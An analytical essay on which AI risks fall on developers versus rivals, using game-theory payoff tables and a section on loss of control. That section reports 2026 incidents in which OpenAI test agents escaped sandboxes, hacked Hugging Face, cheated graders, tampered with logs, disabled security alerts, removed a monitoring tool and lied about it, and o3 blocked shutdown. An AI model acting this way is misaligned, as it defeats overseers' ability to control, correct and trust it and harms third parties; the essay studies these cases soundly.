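# Which AI Risks Fall on the Developer and Which Fall on Rivals

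## The claim that some AI risks restrain their own builders

Artificial intelligence can harm its developers or other people. A company may lose control of a system in its own data centre, a criminal may use an obedient system against strangers, and an army may use one against its enemy. Who suffers the harm affects whether the companies and states competing to build the most capable systems (frontier AI) have selfish reasons to go slower.

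The developer is whoever decides how fast to build a frontier system, usually a company and sometimes a state. A rival is another company or state competing for the same lead. Restraint means building or deploying more slowly, or not at all, to reduce risk. Restraint is unilateral when it does not depend on rivals doing the same.

Self-interest supports restraint if the dangers of AI fall mostly on the developer. For example, no treaty would be needed to prevent a machine that injures whoever switches it on, because nobody who understood the machine would want it. But if the dangers fall mostly on rivals, AI is more like a weapon that injures only the enemy. Everybody would want that weapon, and the fear that the other side will get it first would make them want it sooner, so something other than self-interest has to restrain the developer. Most of the difficulty arises because a single AI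 system can pose both kinds of danger.

### Four kinds of risk

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot promptly stop. Suppose a company sets a system to run its research, and training has left the system with a goal that nobody intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why that could turn dangerous: power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system may learn to seek them whatever it is after. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

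Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner worries that AI could design germ weapons cheap enough for terrorist groups.

Cyber offence means using AI to break into or disable a rival's computers. Aschenbrenner imagines hacking that could cripple much of an adversary's military. Military use means putting AI into weapons and the command of armed forces, as with the autonomous drone swarms he also expects.

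Loss of control may harm rivals as well as the developer, although people usually assume that it hurts the builder and that misuse, cyber offence and military use hurt somebody else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats an uncontrolled superintelligence (a system far beyond human performance in nearly all economically relevant work) as a public cost, because it threatens both the developer and the rival. The categories of risk also overlap. A gang that uses an AI system to hack a hospital commits misuse, while an intelligence service that hacks a rival's army engages in cyber offence, but both may use the same technique.

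### Why nobody eats sand

The claim about self-restraint goes back to Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. When she published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), people who feared extinction from AI mostly treated slowing it down as hopeless, because it seemed to require the whole world to keep a promise that every party had reason to break.

She answered that the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand, without a treaty, because people know that eating it is bad for them. If powerful AI is so risky that building it is a bad bet for the builder, she argued, then spreading good information could achieve much of what people expect from a treaty.

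That argument holds only if building is bad for the builder on balance and the builder knows it. Grace grants that either condition can fail. The people in charge may be firmly attached to a mistaken view. Or building may be good for them on balance, because the harms come late and they care a great deal about a chance at scientific success.

She also lists technologies that societies held back even though they would have been profitable. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have made little effort to clone or genetically alter humans, although they have no explicit agreement on it and the first to try might gain an advantage. These cases are evidence against the idea that every profitable technology arrives as fast as it can. They give weaker support to the claim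 that builders hold back when a technology could harm them, because rules and stigma restrained these technologies and the builders often stood to gain.

### From an arms race to a coordination game

The sand example is easy because eating sand gives nobody an advantage over their neighbours. AI developers do expect to gain an advantage over their rivals, so Grace next asks what game they are playing. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. She starts with an ordinary arms race. A player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who ends the round with more weapons than the other takes ten units from them. Each cell in the table below gives player A's result first, then player B's.

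| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. A does better by building whatever B does, so building is A's dominant strategy. B has the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and end up at −1, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

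The result is also stable, meaning neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have more than one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Once both are at either shop, neither wants to walk to the other one alone.

Grace then changes the rules. If anyone builds, there is an even chance that everything goes up in smoke and each player loses ten units. If the world survives, the old rules apply. On average the players can now expect this:

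| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Building alone now brings −1 instead of 9, because the 50% chance of taking ten units and the 50% chance of losing ten cancel out, leaving only the one unit used to build. A no longer has a dominant strategy. A prefers to hold back if B does, and to build if B builds, since −6 is better than −10. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual building, and both players prefer restraint. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for rabbits if they doubt each other.

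The chance of catastrophe, *p*, determines which game the players are in. Under Grace's rules, building alone brings 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes 45%. Building against a rival who also builds brings −1 − 10*p*, which is worse than the −10 from holding back once *p* passes 90%. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a coordination game between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the rival does. These percentages don't describe the real world, because Grace made up the payoffs, as she says herself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the same warning about their own table of the prisoner's dilemma, where what counts is the order of the payoffs.

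A version by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, keeps the risk but leaves out the plunder. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Against a competitor who rushes, rushing is attractive because it lowers the risk and leaves the better side in charge if humanity survives. Against one who holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Carlsmith notes that each side's best choice in a coordination game depends on what it expects the other to do, so a country that announces that its opponent will surely race, and races accordingly, may cause the opponent to race.

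He points out that his example works only for players who believe the numbers. A government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy will rush whatever others do, and it will not even want everyone to slow down. Rearranging the true payoffs does not help with such a player.

In one case from Grace's spreadsheet model, restraint is the best selfish choice even against a rival who is certain to race. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and the rival puts nothing into safety. Grace sets the danger low, with a 7% chance that a system nobody has made safe causes doom and another 7% chance that it locks in a mediocre future. A player who works only on safety gives up any chance of arriving first, but half of that safety work carries over to the rival. The player still does best this way, because a fairly safe win by the rival is better for the player than its own reckless win.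 This result depends heavily on the carry-over. Grace reports her friends' objection that a rival in a hurry might ignore the borrowed research, and she says that the models probably aren't very good. The case is enough to show that racing against a racer is not automatically the selfish choice, but not to establish how often holding back would be.

### Wooden horses

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that those who object that the companies are plainly racing, and say so, mix up what people do with what is in their interest. Chess champions can play ferocious chess in a hall where every prize is for checkers. Their strategy is a mistake because, although they are playing chess, they are not in a chess tournament.

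Grace's main analogy comes from Troy. Several cities strain to haul wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to finish before its enemies do. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a citizen can't tell which from the fact that other cities are hauling theirs in. Grace cares about the difference between a race and mere hurry because people use the race as an excuse, both for imposing large risks on everyone else and for giving up on talks with rivals. Both excuses hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

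The distinction is sound, but it settles less than it may seem to. In the coordination game, a rival's conduct changes the best reply, even if the rival is acting foolishly. The soldiers hidden in the horse also sack only the city that hauls it in, whereas the catastrophe in the 2022 game hits everyone, including a player who built nothing. A city has good reason to refuse a suspicious horse on its own, but much less reason to refuse alone if a neighbour's horse can burn down both cities. An earlier image of Grace's, published in TIME in 2023, fits this shared danger better. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and one person starts to sprint because Bob might run for the riches and he trusts his own footing more than Bob's.

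### The case for racing

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, released in June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the work's thesis. He argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so whoever has it would dominate those without it. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 because the coalition's weapons were 20 or 30 years ahead. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to give as large an advantage.

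He calls a treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Arms control worked in the 1980s, he says, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like an agreement to hold no warheads at all, where one secret programme could win everything.

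This view has spread. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject it, point to a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) formally model the contest between two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

Hunter Ash sharpened the argument in a 2026 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes and rebuts. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. For those who fear AGI, however, building it is the same as using it, and a country that abstains has no means of retaliating. Ash concludes that abstaining makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post replies that a threshold near 50% makes sense only if catastrophe is about as bad as victory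 is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. However, I find no answer in the post to the problem of a rival that builds in secret, and it concedes that verification is the hard part.

Aschenbrenner accepts that AI could harm its builder. He expects extreme safety risks, and he thinks a developer may have to stop for six months at a critical moment to get them under control. He argues that a country two years ahead can use part of its lead for safety, but a country two months ahead has no time to spare. On this view, a country has to build a lead before it can exercise restraint. But, as Carlsmith observes, if everyone sprints to build a lead they can later give up for safety, nobody may end up with much of one.

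Fear of a rival can also outweigh a danger that officials fully understand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They might build a dangerous machine to stop a rival from building it first.

Grace and Aschenbrenner therefore agree that AI may turn on its builder, but disagree about how that danger compares with what a rival could do. The comparison depends on how much of each kind of harm falls on the developer, and how much of that the developer could avoid by holding back. When is avoiding that harm reason enough for a developer to hold back, either alongside its rivals or alone?

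## Who bears a harm, and who can avoid it by holding back

A developer that asks whether to hold back for its own sake has to compare what happens if it builds with what happens if it refrains, assuming its rivals act the same way in both cases. Only harm that it would suffer if it builds and escape if it refrains gives it a selfish reason to stop. A developer may face a great deal of harm and still be able to avoid very little of it by holding back.

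Own harm is harm that an actor suffers only if that actor itself builds or speeds up. Shared harm falls on everyone, whichever actor causes it. External harm falls on rivals or third parties and spares the actor who causes it. (A third party is anyone harmed who is neither the developer nor a rival in the race.)

A machine that electrocutes whoever switches it on, and nobody else, does only own harm. A person who leaves theirs off is safe, even if all the neighbours have switched on theirs. An artillery shell does external harm, because it kills people where it lands. The gunner may well be killed by the enemy's shells, but refusing to fire would not stop those. The same gun can also do own harm if a shell bursts in the barrel.

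### The bomb and the air

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, once worried about an almost pure case of shared harm. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains an interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, and release more energy. If that energy set off further fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

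Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Three Manhattan Project scientists later set out the calculations in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and concluded that the heated air would always lose more energy to radiation than the reactions supplied.

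Compton's view of the risk is disputed. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported him saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". By her account, he approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. According to Horgan, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere.

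The remark about slavery, whoever first made it, makes sense only on the unstated assumption that American restraint would have removed the danger to the atmosphere. If the Nazis were going to win the war with ordinary weapons, giving up the American bomb would have removed that danger, though it would have meant living under Nazi rule. But if German physicists were about to explode a bomb of their own, the danger would have remained, and the Americans would have risked both slavery and the end of mankind.

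A second bomb would not have added to the danger. Whether a bomb of a given size can ignite the air is a fact of physics, the same in New Mexico as in Germany, so if the first bomb did not ignite it, another like it would not either. An American who believed in the danger therefore had little to gain from refusing alone, but much to gain from showing the Germans the calculation, since ignition would have harmed them too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this comparison in a footnote, which says that an agreement not to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt if the chance of ignition had been high enough.

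The table below gives the share of the harm from a technology that an actor spares itself by refusing to use it.

| | If the rival also refuses | If the rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine that kills only its operator** | All of it | All of it |
| **Bomb that ignites the atmosphere** | All of it | None of it |
| **Artillery shell** | None, since the enemy suffers it | None, since the enemy suffers it |

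### A race with a prize

A harm that an actor can avoid may still be worth suffering if the prize is large enough. Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, offer a simple model for weighing the harm against the prize. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first.

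The country that develops the technology first receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology afterward. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Accelerating against a rival who has also accelerated raises it from *x* to 0.5. The improvement is the same in both cases, and winning rather than losing is worth *A* − *B*, so the gain from accelerating, before costs, is

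*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Then *G* is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect 60, the average of 100 and 20. If one accelerates alone, it can expect 76 before costs, and the other can expect 44.

Abraham and colleagues find that which game the countries are in depends on whether the cost *c* is larger than *G*. With a cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 66, more than the 60 it would get from mutual restraint, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so mutual restraint is stable and the countries are in a coordination game.

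Once the rival has accelerated, however, the size of *c* doesn't affect the country's choice. The country bears *c* whether or not it joins in, and joining would still gain it 16 even if *c* were 3,000. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because, in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

*G* can also change. It would fall to 4 if accelerating hardly improved the odds (*x* = 0.45), or if the loser could adopt the technology very easily (*B* = 80). It would rise if the winner would dominate the loser, as Aschenbrenner expects. The RAND model keeps *B* positive, but if *B* were −60, the same formula would give a *G* of 32, and a shared cost of 30 would no longer hold anyone back.

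*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes instead that, in its model, the awfulness of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The two models disagree because they define restraint differently. In the RAND model, restrained countries race more slowly but somebody still wins, so each has an even chance of losing and can improve its odds by cheating. In the post's model, restraint means that nobody builds, so nobody loses. A treaty that only slows development therefore leaves a temptation to cheat that a treaty to stop would remove, at least while both sides keep to it.

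### The same cost in three places

Abraham and colleagues combine misuse, uncontrolled AGI and instability between great powers into a single cost *c*, which both countries bear. They mention that one country might be better than its rival at shifting the risk onto others, but they do not model this. The tables below extend their model by keeping the cost at 30 and changing who bears it. Each cell gives country 1's expected payoff first.

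If each accelerating country pays 30 and nobody else pays anything, the harm is own harm:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 44, 46 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 46, 44 | 30, 30 |

If its rival holds back, Country 1 gets 60 by holding back too and 46 by accelerating. If its rival accelerates, Country 1 gets 44 by holding back and 30 by accelerating. Holding back is therefore its best choice either way. It may lose the race, but it would rather lose than bear a harm of 30 for a better chance of winning.

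If both countries pay 30 as soon as either accelerates, the harm is shared, as RAND assumes:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

Country 1 still does better by holding back if its rival does, with a payoff of 60 rather than 46. But it now does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates, with a payoff of 30 rather than 14. Its best choice is to match its rival, which makes this the coordination game.

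If each accelerating country inflicts a cost of 30 on its rival and pays nothing itself, the harm is external:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 14, 76 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 76, 14 | 30, 30 |

Each country now does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 76 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 30 instead of 14 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 30 each, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

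In all three tables, each side gets 60 if both hold back and 30 if both race. Two governments can therefore know that a race would leave both of them much worse off and still not know which game they are playing. They also need to know what happens when only one of them races.

The outlook is worse when the harm falls on third parties. Two countries that race would then get 60 each, the same as if both held back, while outsiders would suffer the damage. Neither country would have a selfish reason to want even a mutual agreement to hold back, unless something like a liability law made it bear the outsiders' losses.

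### When restraint pays

Most real systems would cause several kinds of harm at once. Let *o* be the harm that each accelerating country causes only to itself, and let *s* be the harm that both countries bear when one accelerates. If the second country also accelerates, the shared harm rises by a fraction *m* of *s*, so the second country adds no shared harm when *m* is 0 and doubles it when *m* is 1.

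A country facing a restrained rival would bring both costs on itself by accelerating, so restraint pays when

*o* + *s* > *G*.

A country facing a racing rival already suffers *s*. By joining the race it would add only its own cost and the extra shared danger, so restraint pays when

*o* + *ms* > *G*.

Neither condition includes external cost, because a purely selfish developer does not bear it, even though it may be enormous and may be the best moral reason to stop. The conditions also omit any harm from the rival that racing does nothing to prevent. If winning would prevent that harm, it belongs in *B* and makes racing more attractive.

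Own harm alone doesn't guarantee restraint either. If *o* is 10 and there is no other harm, a country gets 66 rather than 60 by accelerating alone, and 50 rather than 44 by joining a rival that is already racing. Both countries therefore accelerate and end up at 50, below the 60 each would get if both held back, even though each could have avoided all of the harm by staying out.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found something similar in a more complex race. Players develop AI over many rounds. Unsafe players skip precautions, which saves money and makes them faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. In the basic model, the setback hits only the unsafe player, so it is own harm. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better, and Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour spreads.

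In a model of a short race, where the final prize is much larger than the income from any single round, suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The players as a group do better acting safely once the chance of a setback passes 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only once that chance passes 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players copy unsafe behaviour even though setbacks harm only the players who act unsafely.

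The risk of a setback does little to deter recklessness because a setback can take away only what a player has won, and a safe player with a reckless opponent wins almost nothing. In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 rounds and the chance of a setback is 60%. Against a reckless opponent, their payoff formulas give a reckless player about 31 units per round, after accounting for setbacks, and a safe player about 2. Stronger deterrence would require a harm that extended beyond the prize, such as the loss of an existing business.

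Han and colleagues then let the setback hit the safe opponent too. In the short race this changes little, because the safe player had hardly anything to lose. In a very long race, where players earn mostly from the individual rounds, it makes recklessness more common, because precautions are worth less when an opponent's setback can wipe out both players' earnings. With the costs from their examples and no monitoring, their formula implies that safe players are more likely to displace reckless ones than the reverse once the chance of a setback passes 64%. If the setback takes the safe player's earnings as well, the threshold rises to 74%.

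Han and colleagues count this extra risk-taking as an improvement in social welfare because it brings more innovation. But they measure welfare by the players' average payoff. This calculation leaves out everyone outside the race, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether the public would be better off.

A country may also hold back because of the income it earns during a race, as Abraham and colleagues show in a second version of their model. Any round may bring AGI, and until then each country earns a return on its progress so far. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of bringing AGI, so that nine rounds pass on average without it. If a country that accelerates alone earns one unit less per round than it would under mutual restraint, it loses an average of 9 before AGI arrives. Adding a shared cost of 10 brings the total to 19, which outweighs the gain of 16, although the shared cost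 alone would not. But a company that sells each new model as it appears may well earn more by accelerating, and then the wait gives it more reason to do so.

Countries can also make threats when the rounds repeat. Each can promise to hold back until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Abraham and colleagues find that this can sustain restraint when AGI is likely to be far off and both countries are better off in the meantime if they both hold back than if they both race. The threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

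### What a second reckless project adds

For a developer whose rival is already racing, much depends on *m*. Return to a gain of 16 and a shared cost of 30, with no own cost. Against a restrained rival, restraint pays comfortably, since 30 exceeds 16. Against a racing rival it pays only if 30*m* exceeds 16, which requires *m* to be above about 0.53. A second reckless project would have to add more than half as much danger as the first. If it adds less, some own cost has to make up the difference:

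| *m* | Shared harm avoided by staying out | Own cost needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | More than 16 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | More than 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | More than 1 |
| 1 | 30 | None |

The required *m* shrinks as the catastrophe grows. If the shared loss were 1,000 and the gain still 16, restraint would be the better choice once *m* passed 0.016. A developer that took extinction seriously would therefore have reason to stay out even if its own project had only a small effect on the risk. But if *m* is exactly zero, as in the RAND model, no catastrophe is large enough to justify restraint. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and say the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

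For AI, *m* is zero if a single winner's system decides everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes this is the case because the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from arising. If the rival will build recklessly anyway, a second, equally reckless developer changes who might lose control but not the probability that someone does. A commenter on the post points out that the result changes if a loser's misaligned system can also cause doom. Mutual restraint can then become the only stable outcome when the probability of doom is high enough.

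At the other extreme, every reckless project adds its own danger. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that nobody can stop. One project creates a 10% risk and two create a 19% risk, so the second adds nine tenths as much as the first, and *m* is 0.9. This fits a world where several companies run dangerous systems at the same time and none is far enough ahead to contain the others' mistakes.

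The number of projects matters less if they all fail for the same reason. If every developer uses a training method with the same hidden flaw, the second project may reveal no worse danger than the first, just as a second bomb would have exploded in the same nitrogen. In that case *m* could be close to zero even if no single developer wins. It would be higher if disasters came mainly from carelessness inside each company, such as a badly secured data centre.

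The calculations so far treat the prize and the catastrophe as separate, another simplification that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy the winner's prize, so *G* should shrink as catastrophe becomes more likely. In Grace's game, a second builder adds no danger, but holding back is still the best reply to a builder when catastrophe is nearly certain, because the expected prize is then worth less than the cost of building.

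A developer may even believe that *m* is negative. In Carlsmith's example, a country that enters a race against a rushing competitor, with even odds of winning, would cut the risk of extinction from 60% to 55%. The argument depends on that country being the more careful of the two. Both countries can believe they are the more careful one and race for that reason, though at most one of them is right.

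## Loss of control and the developer that builds the system

Loss of control looks like the AI risk most likely to restrain the developer that builds the system. Nobody can direct the damage done by a system that has stopped obeying, as an army can direct its drones. The argument that such a system threatens its developer in particular has three premises. First, the system runs on the developer's machines, so it can damage those first. Second, the developer is the one who could shut it down, so a system that works to keep running has to overcome the developer before anyone else. Third, a system strong enough to defeat a rival's military is also strong enough to defeat its owner.

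The last premise is about systems that nobody has built yet. The other two apply to any system that gets out of control, and a series of accidents at the leading AI companies in 2026 shows how well they hold.

### The system runs on the developer's machines

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to its technical report on the incident, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

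Some of the damage fell on OpenAI. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down an internal service that supplied software packages for research. Investigators then discovered an intrusion that had given OpenAI's own agents administrator-level control of the service. Between 13 and 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers. The company reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

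Outsiders suffered more. The agents ran code on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for later attacks.

The premise is therefore right about where a system runs, but a system with internet access can do damage on other people's machines while its own program stays in the developer's data centre.

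A model may also leave its developer's machines, either because the developer publishes it for anyone to run or because a rival steals it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on a race between states to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn that capable state spies could take a model despite strict security, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If a stolen copy escaped control, the thief's machines would be the nearest to it, even though someone else had built the system.

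Caution about releasing models would not have prevented the July attack either, because the model that drove most of it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To avoid the harm, OpenAI would have had to build the model later or test it under tighter controls.

### The developer could shut it down

OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they reached Hugging Face, but the people with the authority to do so did not understand what was happening. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed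 testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the June alarm and almost a week after the break-in had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

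Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was involved. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible, based on a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Detection alone may not be enough either. On 20 September another OpenAI agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. California has since sued the company. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation.

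A system may also interfere with the people or tools that watch it. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, describes a 2025 stress test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down. tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, a Lithuanian news report, covers two cases at OpenAI's own offices that the company disclosed in October 2026. One coding agent was told not to send messages through the workplace chat application, and treated this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed the tool that monitored its activity and later denied it to a programmer. OpenAI says it has no convincing explanation yet. The agents may have followed instructions too zealously, or they may have some tendency to avoid oversight.

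A good off switch weakens the argument for self-restraint, because a developer that can reliably end a loss of control before it suffers much has little to fear from building the system. The risk of losing control supports restraint only if the developer might fail to use the switch in time and the system would act to stop the developer from using it.

There are theoretical reasons to expect such resistance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about power also applies to staying switched on, because a system can't pursue any goal after its developer has turned it off. But the July attack offers little evidence of resistance. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices for the inquiry they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,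 and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

According to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026), the agents were mainly trying to score well on the test. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. To get a better score, they attacked both OpenAI's systems, which stood between them and the internet, and Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions.

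### A system that could defeat an army

Katzke and Futerman state the third premise most carefully. They grant the main assumption of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They then argue that if that state lost control, a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers would, by definition, threaten the survival of the state that built it.

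A system that could dominate another nuclear power could probably also threaten the state that built it, so the builder has more to lose if control fails when the promised military advantage is larger. An advocate of racing could assume a weaker system, but then there would be less reason to race for it.

This reasoning gives better support for the claim that a loss of control would be severe than for the claim that it is likely. An owner has defences that an enemy lacks. The owner controls the power supply, decides what the system can connect to, and can test the system before giving it weapons. A system that could beat a foreign army with its owner's factories and satellites might do very little without them. Its ability to defeat an enemy therefore doesn't show that it could escape its owner's control.

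Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall probability of losing control, but they argue that the military assumption raises it. A decisive advantage requires very fast improvement, because if AI improved gradually, other states could keep pace or interfere with the leading project before it finished. That speed leaves little time to work out how to control each new system, and methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one. A race adds to the danger by drawing money and researchers away from work on control.

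The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a decisive advantage to very fast improvement. Aschenbrenner considers a lead of one to three years decisive, and a lead that long would leave time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would notice a slowly growing lead and would steal the research or intervene before it became decisive. That seems likely if the leading project is easy to observe, as they believe it would be, but it is a prediction about how states would behave and does not follow from the definition of a decisive advantage.

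The premise also does not apply to weaker systems. Agents that can copy a company's private code can do real harm even if they are far from able to defeat the company that runs them.

### Would each state hold back by itself?

In 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the United States and China would each give up AGI out of national self-interest, even without an agreement between them. He reasoned that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting a domestic company build an uncontrollable system that would strip it of power. Once each had prevented this at home, he thought, both would want to coordinate to prevent it everywhere else.

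Neither government was behaving this way, and Tegmark thought this was because their leaders did not yet understand the payoffs. He blamed a well-funded campaign to persuade them that researchers would learn to control AGI in time, and compared it with earlier campaigns on behalf of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

His conclusion follows easily if the system is certain to be uncontrollable. Katzke and Futerman consider a case where loss of control is possible but not certain. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build the system instead. China would then either lose control itself or gain a decisive advantage over the United States, and a state that puts its own survival first considers both equally bad. The United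 States therefore builds, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and stopping carries a 20% risk.

Let *p* be the chance that a state loses control of its own system, and *q* the chance that its rival builds one if the state stops. If building first keeps the rival from building at all, as in the example, the state does better by building whenever *q* is greater than *p*.

A state will therefore build if it thinks the probability that its rival will go ahead is greater than the danger *p*. If both governments put *p* at 10%, they would need to trust each other a great deal to hold back, because each would build as soon as it thought the other more than 10% likely to go ahead. Two governments that shared a very high estimate of the danger, such as 95%, would have good reason to hold back even if they trusted each other very little, which is close to what Tegmark expects.

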